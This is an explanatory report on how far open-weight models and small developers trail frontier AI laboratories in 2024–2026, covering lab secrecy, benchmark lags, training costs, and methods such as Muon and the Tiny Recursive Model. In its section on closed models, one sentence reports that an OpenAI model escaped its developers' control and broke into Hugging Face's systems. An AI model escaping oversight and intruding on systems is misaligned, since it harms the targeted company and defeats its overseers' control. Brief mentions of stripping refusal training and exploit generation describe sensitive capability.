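EleutherAI copied settings from the GPT-3 paper, but groups that wanted to copy GPT-4 had no published settings to start from. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

For *Publish or profit*, Hemmadi (2024) asked executives and researchers why companies had become more secretive. Richard Socher, head of the start-up You.com, said that all the major laboratories had published constantly until ChatGPT showed how much money they could make by selling models. His company had applied for a patent on using language models in search, and he thought start-ups should publish research only once they were profitable. Some small firms therefore add to the secrecy that other small developers face.

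Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the Toronto start-up Cohere, said that closed models were much further ahead of open ones in multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, than in text alone. Multimodal models appeared after companies had begun to share less, and she saw the wider gap as an effect of that change. She gave no measurements, and open developers may have had other problems with these models, such as the cost of the data.

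In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that researchers found it harder to publish work that could reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. If nobody else publishes the same idea in the meantime, a six-month embargo sets outside developers back six months.

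Staff who leave a laboratory take some of its unpublished knowledge with them, but mostly to other large companies. According to figures from the data firm Zeki, cited by Nolan, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Others founded companies, though not necessarily small ones. David Silver, who helped create AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in his start-up's first funding round.

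The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. However, the researchers had changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. The new entrants can't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 or Mistral, a French developer, from 55 to 18, although the new criteria may explain part of it. One clear change at Meta was that it released its Llama 4 model without a technical report.

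The researchers also award points for disclosing things like energy use, which don't help anyone build a model. The results on training data are more relevant to small developers. Only IBM, which scored 95, gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. Stanford HAI describes DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential companies that release weights, as quite opaque. People who download their models don't learn enough to make the next version.

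### From closed models to open-weight ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI used it to estimate how far the best open-weight models lagged between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, they followed the same steps:

1. They took the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
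2. They looked back through the models that had held the overall record.
3. They found the latest date on which the record-holder was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
4. They counted the time since that date.

Open-weight models were an average of four months behind the frontier, up from three in Epoch AI's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. Edwards and Emberson used a lenient standard for catching up. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it scored higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

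Kimi K2.6, for example, was at least five months behind the frontier by the stricter standard when the Chinese company Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November 2025. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

Over the whole period, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag in months is shorter because Edwards and Emberson count from the last day a matched model held the record, not from its release.

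yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, got a similar answer from another combined score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

These short lags partly reflect the choice of tests. When test questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the WeirdML test, covers nine public tests and eight that are at least partly private. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model doing so. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the others. The lag was smallest around the release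 of R1 and had grown since.

The private tests have their own biases, which would exaggerate the lag. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that accounts for two of the eight, and this could have raised its scores. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the results. But the authors suspect that the lag is even longer in everyday work, because large closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from. They call this speculation, but most small developers do work that resembles no published test, so the private results are probably the better guide for them.

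*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro as well as one from five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for this work even when new. The institute's overall figure of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. In its internal tests, the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

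The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A small firm that can accept a model a few months out of date may therefore save a lot of money.

These figures all describe the past, and AISI warned that its own result does not predict whether open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By 16 October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the frontier on a cyber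 version of the ECI.

| Source | Type of test | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Many tests combined | 4 months (6 by the stricter standard) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Many tests combined | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
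| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

### From the frontier to one gaming card

Most of the models in that comparison are too large for a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated what a person could run on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. The card has 32 gigabytes of memory, or 29.8 in the slightly larger units (GiB) that computers use. About 2.0 GiB goes to the software and 6.6 GiB to the model's record of the text so far, if that text is about 8,000 tokens long. Compressed to roughly 4 bits, each parameter takes 0.54 bytes:

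(29.8 − 2.0 − 6.6) GiB ÷ 0.54 bytes ≈ 42 billion parameters

Epoch AI rounded this down to 40 billion. Models that reason at length need more room for text. At 20,000 tokens, the record grows to about 15 GiB, which leaves space for only about 25 billion parameters.

Epoch AI then drew one trend line through the scores of the best models under the size limit and another through those of the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the lines.

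| Measure | Lag of models that fit on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the better answer) | 12.4 months |

For example, in July 2025 the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. The lag in practical use may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The three shortest lags are also not independent, since the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests.

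More recently, Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among models that could run on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 over the 24 months to May 2026. If the scores are comparable with yaroslavvb's from a month later, the laptop was 13 points behind the best closed model. The result doesn't update Epoch AI's estimate, because the laptop can run larger models than a gaming card can, including one of 57 gigabytes. In August 2026, Meta also released a new model that gaming cards can run, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer. It needs only one graphics card, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

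The lag matters less to someone whose task an older model can already do. One programmer who commented on the WeirdML group's analysis had access to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 but sometimes chose Qwen3.6 27B, a small model from Alibaba. It automated much of the boring work but needed close supervision, so the programmer still understood the code.

### From frontier training to what a small group can train

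Training a model at the frontier is a different matter. Suppose a small group rents a machine with eight H100 chips, the kind Karpathy used for nanochat, and runs it for a year. A well-tuned program might get about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each chip, roughly 40% of the theoretical maximum:

8 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1 × 10²³ operations

Training nanochat took 3.8 × 10¹⁹ operations over four hours. At that rate, a year of training would take about 8 × 10²² operations. It would cost around $210,000 at the price Karpathy paid in January 2026, about $24 an hour.

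Epoch AI publishes estimates of the compute used to train AI models. Its largest estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The table below shows how long the group's machine would take to do as much computation as each model's training required. The figure for GPT-3 comes from the parameter and token counts in its paper.

| Model | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Cost at $24 an hour |
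|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B (Alibaba, 2023) | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1 year | $210,000 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 3 years | $660,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58 years | $12 million |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 660 years | $140 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5,000 years | $1.1 billion |

Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and the two differ by a factor of almost eight, so the distance to the frontier could be from several hundred to several thousand machine-years. The cost estimates are also rough. They exclude failed runs, data and salaries, and large companies often own their chips and pay less per hour.

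The compute needed for a given level of ability clearly falls over time, which partly offsets the small group's 5,000-fold disadvantage. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on the ECI, 148.2 against 147.4, with about an eighty-sixth of the estimated compute, though Moonshot had six more months of other people's progress to draw on and the Grok estimate may be too high. By Cottier's calculation, the small group could match GPT-3 with a year on its machine if it followed DeepMind's 2022 findings. It would still be years behind the frontier. Qwen-7B, which took about that much compute, scored 106.5 on the ECI, while GPT-4 scored 126.0 in the same year.

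Even the small models that run on a gaming card are out of reach for the card's owner to train. Developers now train small models on far more text than the old guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, because this makes a model better without making it more expensive to run. In Epoch AI's summary, recent open-weight models had about 20 times as much text per parameter as that guideline suggests, or some 400 tokens. For a model with 30 billion parameters, all of them active, that means 12 trillion tokens:

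6 × 30 billion parameters × 12 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The group's eight-chip machine would take about 22 years to train that model, at a cost of roughly $4.6 million.

### Dependence on the companies that release weights

Open-weight models can therefore be a few months behind the frontier even if individuals cannot reproduce frontier models themselves. The best open-weight models come from companies that can spend many millions of dollars on training, and those companies can stop releasing new models at any time.

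Meta paused its open-weight releases for about four months in 2026. It had released the Llama models with their weights, but in April it offered their successor, Muse Spark, without them. Hindustan Times' *Meta unveils Muse media generation models, and signals shift to proprietary AI* described the Muse family as a turn away from openness and the expected replacement for Llama. In August, Meta published Muse Glimmer's weights and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that an open-weight Muse Spark followed on 15 October.

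Muse Spark has 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. At Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter, the compressed weights would take about 440 gigabytes, nearly 14 times the memory of an RTX 5090. CNA says two of Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio computers can run it. A small company could afford that setup, but most hobbyists could not.

Chinese companies have supplied many of the strongest open-weight models, but not all of them release every model. Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship Qwen3.6-Max private and published only mid-sized models (Classmethod, 2026). By August 2026, The Straits Times listed Alibaba's newer flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, among the leading open-weight models, along with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Z.ai had also released the weights of its GLM-5 models.

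OpenAI and Google also publish the weights of some models but keep their best ones closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. The open model scores 140.8 on the ECI, more than nine points below GPT-5.

If all these companies stopped sharing models, developers would keep the ones they had already downloaded. But as long as the frontier kept moving, their lag would grow by a month every month, so a four-month lag would reach sixteen months after a year. A volunteer group could not easily fill the gap, since repeating Kimi K2.5's training would cost about $12 million in chip time alone. A government could pay for such training, as France paid for the computing behind BLOOM. The companies are also unlikely to all stop at once, because they work in different countries and have different reasons for sharing. Still, Meta changed its policy twice within about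 four months, and small developers had no say in either decision.

### Safety methods kept inside laboratories

A small developer who builds a product on an open-weight model also becomes responsible for making it safe. The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and improve its protections after release. AISI points out that most of these measures stop working once the weights are public, and that anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Published safety research is therefore especially useful to small developers, who can't afford their own safety team.

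*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, collects accounts from current and former laboratory staff about work that stays private. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the company did a lot of practical safety work, for example on abuse and on attacks that hide instructions in a model's input, but did not publish most of it. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said the company published most of its work on catastrophic risks, but Steven Adler, a former researcher there, said he had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher found it much harder to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Two Anthropic staff members said researchers there were fairly free to publish, but that teams weigh the benefit to others against the effort of writing a paper.

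The essay states confidently that laboratories keep some safety research to themselves, but its explanations are much more tentative. Companies might want to be known as the only safe supplier, or to be ready before their rivals if the law becomes stricter. A company might also hide a technique it finds too expensive to use, so that nobody can criticise it for not using it. The essay suggests that most of the work probably goes unpublished for more ordinary reasons: staff are busy, small engineering improvements don't seem worth a paper, and some results would help people break a model's protections.

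Evidence of deliberate hoarding is stronger in the self-driving car industry than in AI. The essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people who work on self-driving cars saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. Car makers and AI laboratories may behave differently, so the comparison only makes hoarding by AI laboratories plausible.

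Large laboratories share information in ways that don't reach everyone else. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement appeared not to cover methods of prevention. A former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs also tend to spread informally, which helps people who work near one another. An independent developer in another city has to wait for a paper, or guess what the laboratories already know and risk repeating their work.

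### Closed models that small developers cannot use

When companies withheld a model's weights, anyone with a credit card could still pay to use the model through an API. In 2026 that was no longer always true. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, which left ordinary API customers with weaker models. In May, Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's mathematics system, AI Co-Mathematician, as unreleased. Edwards and Emberson warn that their four-month figure may be too low for this reason, since they can score only models with enough public test results.

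Closed models can also refuse whole categories of work. In July 2026 an OpenAI model that had escaped its developers' control broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Hugging Face is a sizeable, well-connected company, and a small firm would hardly have found it easier to get an exemption.

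AISI sees a benefit in the delay before open models catch up, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to fix weaknesses first. This helps small developers only if someone with access fixes the software they depend on, and if the delay is long enough for the fixes to reach users. In a test that Epoch AI published on 29 October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

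## What original advances cost and who made them, 2024–2026

Small developers cannot afford to train frontier models, but they may still invent methods that frontier models use. Researchers usually test a new method on models far smaller than the ones that later use it, so a method can be cheap to develop even if its main use is expensive.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted to know whether limits on computing power would slow AI research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, began with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining that these models or their predecessors used. For each one, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities:

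- **Total operations:** the compute used to train every model in the paper, including those trained only to check which parts of the design mattered.
- **Hardware capacity:** how many operations a second the researchers' chips could perform.

Developing a method can take many chips but few operations. Some innovations only change how chips divide up the work, so the trained model comes out the same. Researchers can test such a method in a few training steps without training a whole model, but they may need hundreds of chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

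The costs below are based on an assumed price of $210,000 for 10²³ operations, roughly the cost of renting eight H100 chips for a year at January 2026 prices. According to Barnett's figures, one H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second.

| Innovation | What it does | Origin | Operations | Hardware, in H100s | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into tokens | University | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | $19 |
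| Transformer (2017) | Basic network design | Company | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | $84 |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts the weights | University | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.3 | $37 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network at a steady size | University | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.15 | $290 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Divides a model's memory among chips | Company | Negligible | 50 | – |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Computes attention with less memory | University | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 | $1,300 |
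| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses the model's record of the text so far | Company | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown | $330,000 |

All the experiments in the Transformer paper together took about as much compute as one run of Karpathy's nanochat. Of the 36 innovations in Barnett's appendix, about half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Only about a third stayed within both limits, because many of the methods that took few operations had been tested on large clusters.

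Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew by a factor of 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the cost of the experiments almost doubled annually. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, or about $2 million at the price above. At today's prices, an individual could easily pay for the Transformer's experiments, but few could pay $2 million.

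Barnett's figures underestimate what the research cost. He counted only experiments in the final papers, so he left out failed attempts, the earlier research each paper built on, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helped in large models. The researchers could probably have managed with less, though, if they had needed to. He could not include methods that closed laboratories keep secret, and he did not look at training after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind R1.

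### Cheap experiments, employed inventors

Barnett attributes 29 of the innovations to industry, seven to universities, and none to independent developers. The Transformer's experiments ran on one machine with eight chips, but the paper came from a team of eight, most of them at Google. Their salaries alone would have far exceeded a hobbyist's budget.

This count probably understates what outsiders contributed, because it depends on whom the model developers cited. DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3, and Barnett notes that companies tend to cite their own work. For one entry, the larger RoPE base for longer texts, Barnett's source is a Meta paper from September 2023, whose experiments took about 10²² operations. But the hobbyist bloc97 had posted much the same change that summer.

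An independent developer's idea can therefore end up in a large model without the developer getting credit. But someone still had to show that the idea was reliable, and in this case a company paid for that.

### Muon

Muon is a recent example of a method that began outside the large laboratories and received credit. It is an optimiser, the procedure that updates a model's weights after each batch of training text. AdamW had been the usual choice for years. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented *Muon* as an alternative on a public code page and in a blog post by Keller Jordan, who led the work.

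The weights in a layer form a grid of numbers, and so do the changes an optimiser makes to them. Any such grid can be broken down into a set of independent directions, each with its own strength. Jordan's group observed that in ordinary training a few directions are much stronger than the rest. Muon makes them nearly equal:

1. It calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight.
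2. It adds the gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, called momentum, to smooth out random variation between batches.
3. It divides the resulting grid by its overall size, so that no direction has a strength above 1.
4. It applies a formula to the grid five times, which brings the strengths close to 1.
5. It multiplies the grid by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

In step 4, each round changes a direction's strength s as follows:

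new strength = 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

If one direction starts at 0.5 and another at 0.01, five rounds bring them to 0.77 and 0.70, so the fiftyfold difference almost disappears. In the group's tests, any result between about 0.7 and 1.3 worked as well as exactly 1. Calculating the strengths exactly would be far too slow, but the formula uses only multiplication and addition on the whole grid, which graphics chips do quickly. The formula adds less than 1% to the operations in a typical training run.

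Jordan speculated that Muon helps because weak directions contain rare but useful information. The evidence that it works came from public speed contests. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed level of performance as fast as they can on eight H100s. The starting point was Karpathy's published code, which took 45 minutes and cost about $18 at the rental price above. In October 2024, switching from AdamW to Muon made the record-holding run 1.35 times as fast. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

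Jordan thought a speedrun was better evidence that a new optimiser works than an ordinary paper. Researchers who propose an optimiser often compare it with a badly tuned version of AdamW, so the improvement disappears when others try it. In a speedrun, anyone who can tune AdamW well enough to beat the new optimiser can take the record by doing so.

Jordan had help with the project. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse recommended the mathematical technique in step 4, and other contributors made it faster. Yuchen Jin supplied most of the chip time and tested Muon on larger models, including one with 1.5 billion parameters. According to the project's page, matching the largest GPT-2 cost $175 in compute.

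### From a speed contest to Kimi K2

Jordan did not know whether Muon would work on models with more than 20 billion parameters or run efficiently on a large cluster. An individual could not have afforded to test either. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, tested both in 2025 and published its changes to Muon.

*AdaMuon* (2025), which proposes a further variant, describes two problems that Moonshot solved. In long runs, some weights grew too large for the 16-bit format to store precisely. Muon also works only on grids, so AdamW still has to train the rest of the model, and the two methods made changes of different sizes. Developers had to tune a separate learning rate for each. Moonshot's version of the last step is:

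new weights = W − η × (0.2 × √(larger side of grid) × O + λ × W)

W is the grid of weights, O is Muon's evened-out grid, and η is the learning rate. The term λ × W shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing too large. The other addition corrects the size of the change so that one learning rate works for both Muon and AdamW. When all the strengths are 1, a typical number in O is 1 divided by the square root of the grid's larger side, or 1/64 for a 4,096 by 4,096 grid. Multiplying by 64 and then by 0.2 makes the typical change 0.2, about the same as AdamW's.

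For Kimi K2, Moonshot also limited the scores the model uses to decide which tokens to attend to, because very large scores can make training suddenly go wrong (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses Moonshot's two earlier changes, with 0.18 instead of 0.2. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with Muon, and Nvidia's software for training large models now supports Muon.

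Muon reached some of the best open-weight models within about two years. A small group could develop it because each test was cheap and others had published the starting code and much of the mathematics. It reached large models because Moonshot, which had enough chips, adopted it. Moonshot also published its changes, so small developers could learn how to use Muon at that scale.

*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the contest's record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds. Many of the latest improvements appeared only in the contest's shared code, which anyone can read, so a developer who follows only published papers would miss them.

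### The Tiny Recursive Model

Two other recent advances concern ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles manageable, but AI systems long did badly on them. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in 2025.

Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters, in *Less is More* (2025). It solved 45% of the test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in ARC-AGI-2. It scored higher on both than DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters.

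The model makes up for its size by going over the same problem many times. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), which tests a variant, describes two sets of numbers that the network keeps updating. One can be thought of as a draft answer and the other as working notes:

notes ← f(notes, draft + puzzle), several times

draft ← f(draft, notes), once

The program repeats the whole cycle, so each new draft affects the next set of notes. Jolicoeur-Martineau took the idea from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters and used a separate network for each set of numbers. A single shared network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 40% for the earlier model.

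Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau is the paper's only author, but she works at a Samsung AI laboratory in Montreal. Like that of David Wu, who trained KataGo on his employer's chips, her work shows what one person can do within a company. The model is also much narrower than the ones it beat: it solves grid puzzles of the kind it was trained on and cannot write a letter or a computer program. Its success suggests that a small developer may do best to choose a task where a small specialised network can compete.

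### Johan Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

Johan Land describes himself as an independent researcher. On 3 February 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, announced that his system had scored 72.9% on a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that it does not publish. The best entries from anyone else were about 54%. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, explains how it works:

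1. The system sends each puzzle to several commercial models in three forms: as text, as a picture, and as a request for a program that transforms the grid.
2. It collects up to 29 answers with the reasoning behind them. If the first eight largely agree, it stops there.
3. It gives all the answers to three judges, which are also commercial models. Each judge picks the two answers most likely to be right, or combines parts of several into a new one.
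4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two attempts.

Land built his system on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had trained, and he could not have built it if they had not sold access to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produces 21 of the 29 answers, Google's Gemini 3 produces seven and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produces one. All three judges are GPT-5.2. He also used AI tools to help write the software and compare designs.

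He got much more out of the models than anyone had by using them individually. In a run on 167 test grids from the public puzzles, the system solved 128. At least one of the 29 answers was correct for 144 grids. The judges found seven correct answers that a majority vote would have missed and solved one more grid by combining partly wrong answers, so a plain vote would have solved about 120. Most of the improvement over a single model probably came from asking strong models many times in different ways, and less from the judging.

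Land said he did not repeat the run with parts of his system removed because a full run cost about $2,400. The official test cost $38.99 a puzzle, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, which scored 52.9%. Land also faced two problems he could not fix. OpenAI's service was unreliable, and 84% of his requests to GPT-5.2 failed during the public run. In the official test, ARC Prize's privacy setting prevented the models from running and correcting their own programs.

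By the time Land published, newer models had narrowed his lead at a fraction of the cost. He argued that his general design would remain useful after his score was surpassed, because it should also improve the results of better models. But a laboratory could apply the same design to its own unreleased models, which Land could not use.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Muon, the Tiny Recursive Model and Land's system all gave results that their developers could measure without training a large model. Some other important methods bring little benefit unless they are used with a great deal of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that such methods account for most of the progress in pretraining, and that companies with the most compute have benefited the most.

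They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better methods had made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Researchers usually describe an improvement with one number, such as "twice as efficient". Gundlach and colleagues let the number depend on C, the compute used with the old method:

compute needed with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

If f(C) is always 2, a hobbyist and a large laboratory both save half, but if f(C) grows with C, the laboratory saves a larger share.

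The group trained small models with and without various improvements. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two, and their benefits overlapped. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the older type of network that ULMFiT used, whereas multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

The switch from LSTMs to Transformers behaved differently. As the required performance rose, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the group's own experiments. The researchers then extended the trend to the compute of a notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations:

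| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| DeepMind's 2022 balance of model size and text | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The total is still below 22,000, and better data may explain part of the difference. The total is extrapolated far beyond the group's largest model, which had 29 million parameters. It also depends heavily on how quickly LSTMs improve with compute, which few people have studied. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that research from 2025 has shown "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales, but Gundlach's experiments alone do not justify that word.

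Small developers miss much of the benefit that large laboratories get from better methods, but they still gain a lot. They gain more than the starkest comparison by Gundlach and colleagues implies. That study estimates that methods improved only about 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, less than chips improved over a similar period. But eight H100s can do that many operations in about three seconds, and training nanochat took 3,800 times as many. For runs of about 10¹⁹ operations, closer to nanochat's size, the Transformer alone gave a 20- to 50-fold gain, according to an earlier estimate.

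According to Barnett's figures, the Transformer became far more valuable with scale, but its inventors needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to show that it was better. A method that favours large companies can therefore take little compute to discover, if it already helps a little in small models.

Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most additional compute to train larger models and less of it to train on more text. Later studies attributed the error partly to the small models in OpenAI's experiments. According to Barnett, DeepMind used about 10²³ operations to work out the corrected advice, which would cost about $220,000 at 2026 prices. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might make small models worse but large ones better.

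Optimisers seem easier to study using small models. The group found that Adam's advantage over an older optimiser stayed about the same as models grew. They did not test Muon, but if its advantage also holds as models grow, that would help explain how a contest using very small models could produce a method useful for Kimi K2.

What small developers lose through secrecy depends on the size of model the withheld method helps. If a laboratory withholds a method that helps only very large models, small developers lose little directly because they could not have used it, though they may miss out on a better open-weight model from a company such as Moonshot. If the method works at every size, they lose something they could have used at once, but they also have a better chance of finding it themselves.

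### Coding agents as research help

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and debug programs with little supervision. They could let one person do work that used to require several engineers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these agents can also do the research.

The group gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about how language models take on different personalities. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit, rented GPUs and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

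The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

The agents' main problem was poor judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

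Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. For now, their results suggest that agents are most useful to someone who has good research judgement but lacks engineers. Land worked roughly this way, choosing the strategy himself and leaving much of the programming to AI. A beginner would have more trouble telling when an agent had abandoned a good idea too early.

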